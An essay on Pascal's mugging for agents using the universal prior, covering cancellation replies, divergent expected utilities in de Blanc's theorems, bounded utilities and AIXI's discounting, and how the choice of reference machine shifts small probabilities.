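### What hearing the claim changes

By the time the agent has to decide, it has heard the stranger say "3↑↑↑↑3". Every program that fits its observations must therefore produce that statement, even the programs in which he is lying.

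Suppose that the shortest program in which he is honest takes K(N) + B bits, and the shortest one in which he is lying takes K(N) + C bits. Counting only these two, the odds that he is honest are

2^−(K(N) + B) : 2^−(K(N) + C) = 2^−(B − C) : 1

Before the conversation, a world containing this particular threat was improbable partly because the number could have been anything. Once the threat has been made, the program for a true threat and the program for a false one must both specify the number, so its description length cancels and only the remaining difference in program length matters.

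Most of that difference comes from the outer universe and the stranger's powers. The agent has plenty of experience of people who lie for small sums of money, so a program that already explains the rest of its life needs few extra bits to explain a lying stranger. A program with an honest stranger must also describe the outer universe and the powers, and it needs a rule for computing the number of victims from the arrows, which a liar only has to say aloud. None of this gets longer when the stranger adds another arrow. If the difference is 1,000 bits, the odds of honesty are about 1 in 10^301. Those odds make the expected number of lives saved negligible if the stranger offers to save a googol lives, but they remove only 301 of the googol zeros in a googolplex. When Aaronson was asked to give a journalist some feeling for a tower of ten million tens, he joked that so many grains of sand would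 fill about that many copies of the observable universe, since dividing such a number by the grains that fit in one universe barely changes it.

A liar can choose any number and will tend to choose a big one, so a stranger's number N is evidence of lying, but this evidence is limited. If an honest being's true number is drawn from the universal prior, it will be N with probability at least about 2^−K(N), while a liar names N with probability at most 1. The number can therefore give at most about K(N) bits of evidence against the stranger, and K(3↑↑↑↑3) is only a few dozen bits in Tromp's language.

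The result is also consistent with Solomonoff's guarantee that the universal prior learns to predict its environment accurately. That guarantee applies to a single environment as data accumulate. Here the data stop after a short conversation, and the environment changes as N grows. The theorem therefore does not limit how wrong a predictor could still be in each case, so it does not imply that a good predictor would grow more sceptical as the promises became more absurd.

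### A total of one

One objection starts from the fact that probabilities can't add up to more than 1. If the probability that exactly N people are at stake were at least 1/N for every large N, the total would be infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit. So the probabilities must eventually fall below 1/N, which seems just fast enough to offset the stakes.

Probabilities that sum to 1 can't exceed 1/N for every number of people N, but they can for some. Consider a prior that gives probability 1/2 to 3 people, 1/4 to 27, 1/8 to 3↑↑3 (about 7.6 trillion), and in general 2^−n to 3↑↑n, with 0 for every other number. These probabilities sum to 1, yet the first four contributions to the expected number of people are 1.5, 6.75, about 953 billion, and a number with trillions of digits.

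Normalisation does guarantee that the exceptions, numbers N with probability at least 1/N, are rare. Their reciprocals can add up to at most 1, so they must thin out as they get larger. Under the universal prior, the exceptions include the simple numbers, such as the stranger's. Someone could insist that a reasonable prior must also make the expected number of people finite, which would rule out the example above. But that extra condition doesn't follow from the laws of probability, and the universal prior doesn't satisfy it.

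### Opposite outcomes

According to the cancellation reply, the stranger might just as easily kill his victims if the agent pays. This reply works only if the killings are equally probable whether or not the agent pays. With a googolplex of lives at stake, the two probabilities would have to agree to about 3.3 × 10^100 binary places before the difference in expected deaths was less than one life.

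In the comments on *Pascal's Mugging*, readers disagreed about whether the stranger's words are evidence either way. One pointed out that typing QWERTYUIOP might, for all anyone knows, set off a catastrophe in the world outside the simulation, yet nobody avoids typing it. Another answered that the stranger has said what he will do, and that people keep their word more often than chance would suggest. Sceptics replied that statistics about people may not apply to a being who claims not to be an ordinary person, and that anyone who opens a conversation this way is probably lying. These are good reasons to think that the link between his words and his actions is weak, but they do not show that it is zero to a googol of decimal places.

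The programs suggest that it isn't zero. Adding an instruction can turn a program in which the stranger does what he says into one in which he does the reverse. If that instruction takes three bits, the reversed program has an eighth of the original's weight and cancels an eighth of the threat. Other programs might make paying the worse choice, perhaps because a being with such powers would have no use for five dollars and is more likely to be setting a trap. In that case the agent refuses, which is what most people want it to do. But it refuses to pay to protect 3↑↑↑↑3 people from the trap, and a slightly different story from the next stranger could make it pay.

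One could guarantee exact cancellation by choosing a reference machine that pairs every program with another of the same length in which the effects of the agent's two options are swapped. A swap limited to this one encounter would be hard to defend as part of a general rule. If the swap covered every choice, the agent could no longer learn what its actions do, because for each program in which eating relieves hunger and fasting does not, an equally probable one would fit the past equally well and reverse the effects at the next meal.

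### Whether valuable outcomes are complex

The last reply is Michael Vassar's suggestion that the agent count any number of identical lives as one life. A human brain has a limited number of possible states, so there cannot be 3↑↑↑↑3 different human beings to kill. Nick Tarleton's version of the threat avoids this limit because the stranger threatens to create 3↑↑↑↑3 units of whatever has negative utility for the agent, rather than killing people.

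*A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* (2010) extends Vassar's idea to cover Tarleton's version. It proposes that utility should grow only with the complexity of the scenario, so that an outcome with 3↑↑↑↑3 units of disutility would be far more complex than the number itself. A short program could still compute the number but not produce an outcome that bad.

Wei Dai objected in the comments that if the agent gives at least one scenario a utility of −3↑↑↑↑3, a program can find such a scenario by going through every possible one and having a copy of the agent's brain rate each. This program's length is at most about K(brain) + K(3↑↑↑↑3), so human values, however intricate, add only a fixed number of bits. Even if describing the brain took 10^15 bits, which is more than 100 terabytes, the prior would be about 10^(−3 × 10^14), and stakes of a googolplex would overwhelm it.

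The search works only if the brain can calculate the ratings. Komponisto, a commenter defending the proposal, pointed out that an agent can't calculate utilities that depend on Kolmogorov complexity, because it is uncomputable. Dai accepted this and proposed another case, in which a button slightly worsens X of 3↑↑↑↑3 identical copies of a utopian planet, where X is a random number with 10^100 digits. Pressing the button makes the scenario vastly more complex, so Dai asked whether the agent should want to press it. Komponisto answered that spoiling planets is always bad, and that complexity only sets a ceiling on utility, so a scenario with utility N must have a complexity of at least about N.

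With such a ceiling, the reply succeeds where the other two fail. An L-bit program can't produce stakes much above L, and L × 2^−L shrinks rapidly as L increases. But the ceiling implies a strange set of values. In Tromp's language, a few dozen extra bits can turn a program that generates one planet into one that generates 3↑↑↑↑3 copies of it, so the ceiling for all the copies together is only a few dozen units higher than the ceiling for one. The ceiling need not be much higher even if the inhabitants are all different. A short program can list every string of 1,000 bits, although most of those strings have no short program of their own, and a short program could likewise generate an immense population with no two members alike. Anyone who thinks a disaster is worse when more people suffer will find this hard to accept.

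The reply also does not change the universal prior, which still gives far too much probability to worlds with 3↑↑↑↑3 victims for an agent who counts each victim equally. The agent can refuse the stranger's demand only by caring less about most of those victims.

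## Why the expected-utility sum diverges

An agent with the universal prior can have a divergent expected utility even if it never meets a stranger. It gives some probability to every computable world, including worlds with enormous stakes that nobody has mentioned, and its expected utility is a sum over all of them. If its utilities are computable and have no upper limit, the sum has no finite value. The agent then has no basis for preferring refusal to payment, or either to any other action.

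### A gamble inside the prior

The standard example of such a sum is the St Petersburg gamble, which Daniel Bernoulli discussed in 1738. A casino tosses a coin until it lands heads. If the first head comes on toss k, the player receives 2^k units of utility. That happens with probability 2^−k, so the expected utility is

1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...

which grows without limit, although the chance of winning more than 1,000 units is only 1 in 512.

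In a comment on Paul Christiano's post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* (2022), a reader pointed out that the universal prior contains a gamble of this kind for every computable utility function without an upper limit. Suppose that a program can calculate the utility U(x) of any outcome x. For each k, the program can go through the possible outcomes one at a time until it finds an outcome x_k worth at least 2^k. The search always ends because utility has no upper limit. Let P be the distribution that gives x_k a probability of 2^−k. A program can compute P using only coin tosses and this search.

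The universal prior m dominates every computable distribution. As Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, puts it, there is a positive number c such that m(x) ≥ c × P(x) for every x. Adding up the outcomes with positive utility therefore gives

Σ m(x) × U(x) ≥ c × Σ P(x) × U(x) ≥ c × (1 + 1 + 1 + ...)

and the right-hand side is infinite for any positive c. If it takes 100 bits to specify P, c is about 2^−100, and the first 2^100 terms add up to only about 1. But the program could just as well have searched for outcomes worth 4^k. The k-th term would then be c × 2^k, which reaches 1 at about the hundredth term and keeps doubling.

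If outcomes can also be arbitrarily bad, the negative terms add up to minus infinity by the same argument, so the total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

The gamble can pay out no matter what the agent does, so it contributes an infinite amount to the expected utility of every action. Observation doesn't rule the gamble out, because for any history the agent has lived through, some program reproduces that history and then runs the gamble.

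### De Blanc's two theorems

Peter de Blanc had already proved, in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), that the sum diverges. His proof covers a wider range of priors and doesn't use dominance. He models the environment as a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent inputs a number, which represents an action, and gets back a number, which represents an observation. It has tried a finite set of inputs and is considering a new one, k. Its hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the results so far.

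The theorem has two conditions. The possible programs are numbered φ_0, φ_1, φ_2 and so on, and p is the prior. First, there must be a computable function p̄ such that 0 < p̄(n) ≤ p(φ_n) for every program φ_n that is one of the hypotheses. Second, the absolute value of the utility must be at least as great as some computable function with no upper bound.

The condition on the prior is mild. The universal prior satisfies it despite being uncomputable, because we can measure the length of a given program, and 2 to the power of minus that length is a lower bound on the program's weight. A much steeper penalty on length would also satisfy the condition, as long as it was computable.

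De Blanc then defines B, a relative of the busy beaver function. B(x) is the largest number that any of the programs φ_0 to φ_x returns on input k, ignoring those that never halt. Like the busy beaver function, B outgrows any computable function f, in the sense that B(x) > f(x) for infinitely many x.

The rest of the proof turns these huge numbers into huge utilities. For each program n, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis with number G(n). On inputs the agent has tried, this hypothesis returns the recorded results. On any other input, it runs program n on k and then searches for an output whose utility is at least as large in absolute value as program n's answer. The hypothesis fits all the evidence, so the agent must give it nonzero probability.

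A program can calculate G(n) from n, and so can also calculate how small the prior of that hypothesis could be. Let q(x) be the largest value of 1/p̄(G(n)) for any n up to x, rounded up. Since q is computable, B(x) is at least q(x) for infinitely many values of x. For any such x, let n be the program that gives the answer B(x). Then

size of the utility ≥ B(x) ≥ q(x) ≥ 1/p̄(G(n)) ≥ 1/(prior of hypothesis G(n))

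If the prior of this hypothesis is one in a trillion, for example, its utility has a magnitude of at least a trillion, so the product of the two has a magnitude of at least 1. Infinitely many hypotheses contribute terms at least that large, so the sum can't converge to a finite value.

In this setting, the environment always gives the same answer to the same input, so the agent knows the utility of repeating an old action, and only new actions have undefined expectations. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) removes this exception. In its model, the agent and the environment take turns, each perception can depend on all the actions so far, and the agent compares whole policies for responding to what it perceives. Its utility depends on the entire infinite sequence of perceptions.

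No program can examine an entire infinite sequence, so de Blanc defines a computable, unbounded utility using the beginnings of sequences. He assumes that a program can read the beginning of a sequence and, at least in some cases, compute a minimum utility that holds however the sequence continues. He also assumes that these minimums have no upper limit. A utility function that counts the happy days an agent has perceived meets both conditions, because later events cannot reduce the count.

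If the utility function is unbounded above in this sense, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If it is unbounded both above and below, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. This holds however much experience the agent has had, because an environment that predicted all the agent's perceptions with certainty is at least as probable afterwards as before.

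### Leaving some worlds out

One reader of the 2007 paper, unable to follow the proof all the way through, tried to construct a counterexample and posted it on a forum. It had a list of possible worlds f_1, f_2, f_3 and so on, where world f_i never returned a number above 2^i. The probability of f_i was 3/4^i, and the utility of an output was simply the output. This utility has no upper limit, yet f_i adds at most

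3/4^i × 2^i = 3/2^i

to the expected utility, and these amounts sum to 3.

But the agent isn't free to choose its list of worlds. One possible function matches f_4 on every input the agent has tried and returns −k on every other input k. It fits the evidence exactly as well as f_4 does, so the theorem requires the agent to give it nonzero probability, but the agent in the counterexample gives it none. The same is true of the function that instead returns 3↑↑↑↑3 on every untried input.

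The reader accepted the correction but wanted to exclude hypotheses whose only support is that no observation has ruled them out, such as the hypothesis that the laws of physics hold on every day except 21 October 2011. Under the universal prior, an exception like this adds only a finite number of bits to the hypothesis's description, so it lowers the prior but not to zero. Excluding the hypothesis would mean giving it a prior of zero, which no later observation could raise.

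It would be less arbitrary to derive the limit from physics. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested multiplying the greatest possible density of data by the volume of space and time a person can still affect before the heat death of the universe. The result is finite, so there would be only finitely many outcomes and utility would have a maximum. This works for an agent that is certain of current physics. But the stranger claims to have powers from outside known physics, and an agent that gives his claim any nonzero probability has to consider outcomes beyond the limit.

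The agent could also ignore every program longer than some number of bits, L. The sum would then be finite, but the choice of L would largely determine the agent's decisions. Even after the complexity penalty, the greatest stakes that L-bit programs can produce usually far exceed everything that shorter programs produce, so raising the cutoff by a few bits could reverse a decision. Alternatively, the agent could keep every hypothesis and let the priors shrink faster than any computable function, but it would then be less responsive to evidence, as discussed in a later section.

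### Caring about what one never sees

De Blanc's 2009 paper also assumes that utility depends only on perceptions, which he regarded as perhaps his most philosophically questionable assumption. He compared it to supposing that a person cares about perceiving their family and friends, but not about the family and friends themselves. The assumption excludes the original version of the mugging, because an agent that cares only about its own perceptions has no reason to protect 3↑↑↑↑3 people it will never see. The stranger could still tempt it with 3↑↑↑↑3 happy days.

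The theorem doesn't cover an agent without this assumption, but de Blanc thought the argument might extend to other kinds of utility. The dominance proof suggests it often does. Suppose an agent values whatever happens inside a world, seen or unseen, and a program can calculate this value. Another program can then search for a world worth at least 2^k and run it. To avoid divergence, the agent would have to value a world differently depending on whether a search had found it, which seems a strange thing to care about.

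*A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (Mennen 2012) describes an agent with values of this kind. Its utility function depends on everything that happens when the agent carries out a sequence of actions within a given program. One advantage is that the agent gains nothing by tampering with its own reward signal. Mennen assumes that utilities are bounded, noting that the expected utility might not converge otherwise.

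### Utilities that no program can calculate

Both theorems and the dominance proof rely on a program being able to search for valuable outcomes. De Blanc therefore suggested that an uncomputable utility function might avoid the divergence. His example is an agent that values each sequence of perceptions at its Kolmogorov complexity. This utility function is unbounded, but he states that every policy has finite expected utility.

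Whether the expected-utility sum diverges depends on the prior. The sample prior in de Blanc's paper gives the i-th program in the list a weight proportional to 2^−i, which is far smaller than the universal prior would give it. For example, the millionth program is only about 20 bits long, so the universal prior gives it a weight of about one in a million, whereas de Blanc's sample prior gives it about 2^−1,000,000. With weights that small, the sum converges.

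With the standard universal prior, the expected-utility sum diverges, at least for finite outputs, when the utility of a string s is K(s). Tadaki proves that the sum of K(s) × 2^−K(s) over all strings s is infinite. If the sum were a finite number d, dividing every term by d would give a semimeasure that a program could approximate from below (apart from some adjustment for very short strings). By dominance, its values could be at most a fixed multiple of 2^−K(s). This is a contradiction, because they are K(s)/d times 2^−K(s) and K(s) has no upper limit. The same proof works for utilities that grow much more slowly, such as the logarithm of K(s).

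This also affects the proposal to cap a scenario's utility based on its complexity. The cap stops any single stranger from exploiting the agent, but there are so many outputs of each complexity that their contributions can still add up to infinity.

Some unbounded utility functions do give a finite sum. Suppose that saving N lives is worth the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a number at least as large as N. This value grows without bound, but more slowly than any computable unbounded function. The sum converges because the universal prior assigns a total probability of only about 2^−n to numbers too large for n-bit programs to print. However, this utility function has most of the disadvantages of a bounded one and gains little from being unbounded. In Tromp's lambda calculus, a googol lives would be worth at most 38 units and 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at most 44, so an agent with these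 values would be nearly indifferent between the two. No program could calculate the agent's utilities in general.

### Preferences without a ceiling

De Blanc considered a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest remedy. If no outcome's utility exceeds b in absolute value, expected utility can't either, because the probabilities add up to at most 1. This holds for every prior.

The best argument for a bound may be how little it takes to get a contradiction without one. Christiano doesn't assume that the agent has a utility function, or that it can compare every pair of options. He assumes only that some lotteries are better than others, and shows that three plausible conditions can't all be true:

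- No two lotteries are each better than the other.
- There is an endless series of prizes X₀, X₁, X₂, ... in which a coin toss between X₀ and the next prize is always better than the present prize for certain.
- If every component of a lottery is replaced by something better, the lottery as a whole gets better.

Suppose a lottery gives a 1/2 chance of X₀, a 1/4 chance of X₁, a 1/8 chance of X₂, and so on. If we replace each prize with a coin toss between X₀ and the next prize up, every replacement is an improvement, so the new lottery should be better than the old one. But half of each prize's probability now goes to X₀, which gives X₀ a total chance of 1/2. The other half goes to the next prize up, so X₁ gets half of 1/2, X₂ gets half of 1/4, and so on. These are the same chances as before, so the lottery would have to be better than itself.

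A person could respond by refusing to rank lotteries whose expected values are infinite. But suppose one lottery offers a 1% chance of playing the St Petersburg gamble and a 99% chance of a billion years of torture, and another swaps the two chances. Both have infinite expected utility, so an agent that treated all such lotteries alike would be indifferent between them, though hardly anyone is. Christiano also considers ignoring small probabilities, but mixing lotteries can push a possibility below the threshold and reverse the agent's preference, even when there are only finitely many outcomes.

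Matters get worse if outcomes can be arbitrarily bad as well as arbitrarily good. Consider a lottery in which the prizes are +1, −3, +9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The contributions to its expected value are

+0.5, −0.75, +1.125, −1.6875, +2.53125, ...

Pairing the terms from the start gives sums of −0.25, −0.5625 and so on, all negative. Leaving the first term on its own and pairing the rest gives +0.5, +0.375, +0.84375 and so on, all positive. The lottery can therefore be written as a mixture of parts that are all worse than nothing or as a mixture of parts that are all better than nothing. Christiano derives a second contradiction from this, using only the principle that a mixture of lotteries that are all worse than a given outcome is itself worse than that outcome.

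Several commenters replied that the trouble comes from the lotteries, not the utilities. An agent can have unlimited utilities if it considers extremely good and extremely bad outcomes so improbable that it never faces a lottery like these. Christiano answered that his own beliefs already seemed to give divergent expectations, at least for quantities such as the number of happy people. The commenters' reply fails for an agent with the universal prior and a computable utility, because the dominance proof shows that its prior contains the lottery. Christiano advises anyone determined to keep unlimited utilities to stop representing uncertainty with probabilities, which would leave no use for the universal prior.

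### Objections to a ceiling

Few people find a ceiling natural when they think about lives. Suppose that saving n lives is worth

U(n) = n/(n + 10^10)

which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The first life is worth about 10^−10. Once a trillion people are safe, saving one more is worth about a ten-thousandth as much, although it makes just as much difference to the person concerned. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, argues that this is too high a price for solving a technical problem about infinity, since it changes how an agent should rank perfectly ordinary finite options.

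A lower bound on utility has disturbing effects too. Suppose a coin toss will give an agent one day of happiness on heads and give everyone a trillion days of torture on tails. If the torture is already close to the worst possible utility, the agent may willingly make it last forever in exchange for a second day of happiness on heads.

The philosopher Vann McGee argued that people with unbounded utilities are vulnerable to an infinite series of bets that is certain to lose. Yudkowsky denied that mathematics could settle whether utility is bounded, replying that "the utility function is not up for grabs" and that he loved life without any upper limit. This is a fair response to someone who proposes a bound merely to make the sums converge. But Christiano's contradictions arise among preferences themselves, so a person who feels strongly that utility has no bound still has to give up some other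 conviction.

Intuitions about value tend to weaken when the numbers are extreme. Many people would think it foolish to give up a 99.999% chance that everyone lives happily for a trillion years for a 1 in 10^100 chance that everyone lives happily for longer, no matter how much longer. But if utility is proportional to years of happy life, the exchange has higher expected utility once the promised life is long enough.

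### Telling infinities apart

Ord would keep unlimited utilities and use hyperreal numbers for the totals. Standard mathematics gives every sum that grows without limit the same value, +∞, so a half chance of playing the St Petersburg gamble is worth as much as playing it. The hyperreals instead include many different infinities. Each hyperreal is represented by a sequence of ordinary numbers. For example, 5, 5, 5, ... represents 5, and 1, 2, 3, ... represents an infinite number, ω.

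To value a gamble, Ord goes through the utility levels 1, 2, 3 and so on, keeps a running total of their contributions, and treats the sequence of totals as a hyperreal number. In the St Petersburg gamble, levels 2, 4, 8 and so on contribute 1 each, and the other levels contribute nothing. The running totals are

0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, ...

The n-th total is log₂ n, rounded down, so the gamble is worth log₂ ω, rounded down, which is infinite but much smaller than ω. A half chance of playing is worth half as much, as one would hope. Adding the contributions toss by toss would give totals of 1, 2, 3, ... and a value of ω, so the gamble's value depends on the order of the sum.

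One option is definitely better than another if its running total eventually becomes larger and stays larger. If the lead keeps changing, the ranking depends on an arbitrary choice of a mathematical object called an ultrafilter, which nobody can write down in full. An agent with the universal prior might often be in this position, because the running totals for paying the stranger and for refusing would rise in jumps as worlds with greater stakes entered the sum. A jump in favour of paying might be followed by a larger one in favour of refusing, and nothing guarantees that the lead ever stops changing.

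Ord acknowledges further difficulties. Every ticket for the St Petersburg gamble pays a finite amount, so a person who gave up a guaranteed good worth log₂ ω to get one would be sure to regret it. This objection assumes that a gamble can't be worth more than every one of its possible results, and Ord's best guess is that this principle fails in infinite cases. His method also ranks any real chance of an infinitely valuable outcome above every finite outcome. Ord observes that Bostrom's mugging raises much the same problem with finite values, and suspects that the answer lies in limits on how much morality can demand. So the proposal could help an agent compare some infinite expectations, but it wouldn't stop the agent from paying the stranger.

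### How AIXI keeps its sums finite

AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, chooses its actions with a form of the universal prior, and its expected utilities nevertheless converge. Its standard definition, which *Quantum AIXI* (2025) restates, gives it a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and multiplies later rewards by successive powers of a discount factor γ, which is less than 1. The total reward can therefore be no more than

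1 + γ + γ² + ... = 1/(1 − γ)

If γ is 0.99, the agent can never gain or lose more than 100 units, even if a program simulates 3↑↑↑↑3 victims. This discounting also gives a reward a thousand steps away less than a twenty-thousandth of the weight of an immediate one. The prior still gives enormous worlds as much probability as before, and only the reward scale and the discounting keep the expected-utility sum from diverging.

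Replacing the rewards with a more general utility may not avoid a ceiling. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) allows AIXI to have any continuous utility function over histories, with or without rewards. A utility function is continuous if the range of utilities still possible shrinks towards a single number as the agent sees more of a history.

Utilities must have an upper limit if the range of utilities still possible shrinks to a single number as any history unfolds. The agent has only finitely many possible actions and perceptions at each step. If utilities had no upper limit, at least one possible first step would have continuations of arbitrarily high utility, at least one second step after it would too, and so on forever. These steps would form an infinite history along which arbitrarily high utilities always remained possible, so the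 range could never shrink to a single number. In mathematical terms, the space of histories is compact, and a continuous function on a compact space is bounded.

Wyeth and Hutter need continuity because a ceiling alone doesn't guarantee that a best choice exists. In their example, an agent receives a reward only the first time it presses a button, and pressing at step t brings an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t. Pressing at step 2 brings 0.5, and pressing at step 100 brings 0.99. No reward exceeds 1, but waiting one more step before pressing is always better, and an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

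### Where the ceiling goes

A finite sum doesn't guarantee sensible decisions. Capping utility at 3↑↑↑↑3 lives would make every expectation finite, but the agent would still give the stranger five dollars. To refuse, the agent needs a cap low enough that the small probability of the stranger's claim makes the expected gain worth less than five dollars.

The utility function n/(n + 10^10), where n is the number of lives saved, is bounded above by 1. Even 3↑↑↑↑3 lives have a utility slightly below 1, so if p is the probability that paying would save them, the stranger's offer is worth at most p. Suppose the five dollars would otherwise have a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a life, which makes them worth about 10^−13. The agent should refuse if p is below 10^−13, and the stranger can no longer change this by promising more lives. If the honest stranger's program is 1,000 bits longer than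 the liar's, p is about 10^−301, so the agent should refuse.

An agent that sets p at 10^−16, as Bostrom's Pascal did, keeps its money, but one that sets p at 10^−10 pays. Few people can tell these two probabilities apart by intuition. The difference corresponds to about 20 bits of program length.

The required accuracy increases with the ceiling. Someone who cares about the long-term future might replace 10^10 in the formula with 10^50 to keep value nearly proportional to the number of lives up to a much larger population. One life would then be worth 10^−50 and the five dollars 10^−53, and the agent would have to know whether the honest stranger's story was more or less probable than about 2^−176.

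Christiano is more optimistic about large but bounded utilities. If the best outcomes are worth 3↑↑↑3 units, he argues, a sensible agent will try to raise the chance of reaching one of them, probably by staying sane, keeping its options open and learning more about its situation. This is a plausible account of why someone with such values might behave normally. But it still depends on whether paying this stranger is more likely to lead to the best outcome than keeping the money, and both probabilities are very small. If they come from the universal prior, a shift of a few dozen bits between the two sets of programs may be enough to reverse the comparison, and differences of that size are common between programming languages.

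## How the choice of programming language changes the probabilities

A program's length depends on its language, so the universal prior gives different probabilities on different reference machines. A theorem limits how much the probabilities from any two machines can differ. The limit is tight enough for most work in algorithmic information theory, but far too loose for an agent that needs to know whether a stranger's story has a probability of 10^−10 or 10^−130.

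### The cost of a translator

Let U and V be two universal machines. Because U can imitate any computer, some string of bits t makes U behave exactly like V from that point on. Programmers would call t an interpreter for V's language. If p is V's shortest program for a string x, then U also prints x when it reads t followed by p. U may have an even shorter program for x, so

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + |t|

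A translator in the opposite direction gives a similar bound on K_V(x). This is the invariance theorem, and *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) proves it in much the same way. The constant |t| depends on the two machines but not on x.

The theorem carries over to probabilities. With the translator in front, each of V's programs for x becomes a program for U that is |t| bits longer and therefore contributes 2^−|t| times as much. Adding up the contributions gives

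m_U(x) ≥ 2^−|t| × m_V(x)

With a translator of 400 bits, about 50 characters of ordinary text, the probabilities that two machines assign can differ by a factor of up to 2^400, or about 2.6 × 10^120. If V gives a hypothesis a probability of 10^−10, U might give it a probability as low as about 10^−130. Two machines may differ by much less on a given hypothesis, but large gaps also occur between languages that were not designed to produce them. The 119-bit gap between the smallest lambda calculus program and the smallest Turing machine known to exceed Graham's number corresponds to a factor of nearly 10^36.

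Theorists have good reasons not to worry about such a constant. A 400-bit difference in the complexity of a million-bit string is 0.0004 bits per symbol, and it adds only 400 × ln 2, or about 277, to the bound on a predictor's total error. But the philosopher Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that these reasons depend on fixing the machines first and then looking at longer and longer strings. If someone instead fixes the string first and then chooses the two machines, the difference in complexity "can be literally anything".

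In an extreme example from Müller, s is the result of a million coin tosses. An ordinary machine, U_nice, almost certainly has no short program for s, so it gives s a probability of about 2^−1,000,000. A second machine, U_bad, prints s if its program is a single 0, and runs the rest of the program on U_nice if the first bit is 1. U_bad is universal because it can run any U_nice program with one extra bit, yet it gives s a probability of more than 1/2. The invariance theorem still holds, since U_nice needs a translator of about a million bits to imitate U_bad. Someone could build a similar machine with a one-bit program for a world in which the stranger is honest.

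According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), the field usually responds to such cases by proving only theorems that are true for every universal machine. By that standard, the theory provides many results about long-run prediction, but it doesn't give a probability that a particular stranger is telling the truth.

### Green, grue and the eleventh bit

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth calls a universal machine "gruesome" if its shortest program for zeros followed by ones is shorter than its shortest program for zeros alone. The name comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who in 1955 defined an object as "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far has been both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, although the two claims imply different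 colors for the next emerald.

Goodman argued that whether green is simpler than grue depends on which words one starts with. In English, the definition of grue mentions observation, while green needs no such clause. But speakers of a language with basic words for grue and its counterpart "bleen" (blue if already observed, otherwise green) would have to define green as grue if already observed and bleen otherwise. They could argue that green is the more complicated concept.

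The toy language from earlier has a gruesome version, which runs the same programs but flips every output bit after the tenth. In this version, the two-bit program 00 prints ten zeros and then ones forever. Printing zeros forever takes the 11-bit program that prints ten zeros and then ones in the original language. After seeing ten zeros, an agent using the original language assigns a probability of about 1 in 421 to the next bit being 1, while an agent using the gruesome language assigns that probability to the next bit being 0.

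Both agents have applied the same rule correctly. Each language can be described as the other with an extra step that flips the later bits, because flipping them again restores them. Someone who learned the gruesome language first would regard the ordinary one as the version with the flip. Neth concludes that without a principled reason to prefer the ordinary machine, program length gives no reason to expect another zero.

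### Agreement in the long run

Advocates of the universal prior reply that the choice of machine stops mattering as data accumulate. In the toy example this happens quickly. If the eleventh bit is a 0, the gruesome agent has made a bad prediction, but it then assigns a 90% probability to another 0, followed by 94% and 97% if the zeros continue. The 11-bit program for constant zeros now fits the data, and the only alternative left is the instruction that copies random bits.

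David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the general result in 1962. Suppose two priors, p and q, agree about which events have probability zero. As both agents see more of the same data,

largest value of |p(A | data) − q(A | data)| → 0

where A ranges over every event that future data could settle. Neth explains why this applies to universal priors. By the invariance theorem, each gives any event at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other gives it, so neither can rule out something the other allows. The convergence happens with probability 1 according to both agents. Sterkenburg notes that this still leaves exceptions, since any two universal priors have some sequences on which their predictions never come together.

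The theorem also puts no limit on how long convergence can take. However much data an agent has, there is a gruesome machine that agrees with all of it and starts flipping at the next bit. Even after a lifetime of ordinary experience, an agent could have a reference machine on which the simplest continuation departs from that experience on the day the stranger appears. Neth grants that long-run convergence gives the universal prior a kind of objectivity, but accepts that the short run remains as subjective as before.

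### Vanishing differences and lasting ratios

Even substantial convergence may not help with small probabilities, because the theorem measures disagreement as the difference between two probabilities. If one agent assigns a probability of 10^−10 and another assigns 10^−130, they nearly agree by this measure, because the two values differ by less than one ten-billionth.

The ratio between two such probabilities need not shrink. Given any universal machine U, we can build another machine, W, that prints zeros for ever if its program starts with a 0. If the program starts with 400 ones, W runs the rest of it on U. With any other start, W prints nothing. W is universal because it can run every program that U can. It gives any string containing a 1 exactly 2^−400 times the probability that U gives it.

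Suppose two agents, one using U and the other using W, watch the same long run of zeros. Both become almost certain that the next bit is a 0, and the difference between their probabilities for a 1 shrinks towards zero, as the theorem implies. But however long the run, the W agent's probability for a 1 stays lower than the U agent's by a factor of at least 2^399, which is more than 10^120.

Suppose a 1 would mean the loss of N lives, and taking a precaution to prevent this is as bad as losing one life. When the U agent's probability for a 1 has fallen to 10^−10, the W agent's is below 10^−130. For any N between 10^10 and 10^130, only the U agent should take the precaution. More data can move this range to higher stakes but can't narrow it.

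If two agents' probabilities differ by at most d, and the best and worst outcomes differ by R units of utility, the agents' expected utilities for the same action can differ by up to d × R. If R is modest, enough data will make this product negligible. If R is 3↑↑↑↑3, the theorem guarantees that their expected utilities are close only once their probabilities agree to within about one part in 3↑↑↑↑3.

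At stakes that large, a factor of 10^120 in the overall probability makes little difference, since both agents would still expect an enormous loss. The choice of machine matters because it can change which of two opposite outcomes is more probable. Suppose that on one machine the shortest program in which paying saves the victims is three bits shorter than the shortest program in which paying kills them, and on another machine it is three bits longer. Counting only these programs, the first agent gives odds of 8:1 that paying saves the victims, while the second gives odds of 8:1 that it kills them. All these probabilities might be below 10^−300, so the agents would count as having converged almost perfectly. They would still disagree about whether to pay, and each would expect the other's choice to cause an enormous loss.

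Convergence helps even less if the victims are in a world the agent will never observe. The theorem covers only events that future data could settle, and no data can change the odds between a program that simulates the victims and one that prints the same observations without simulating them. Two agents who start with different odds will always keep them, and here even the absolute difference between their probabilities can remain large.

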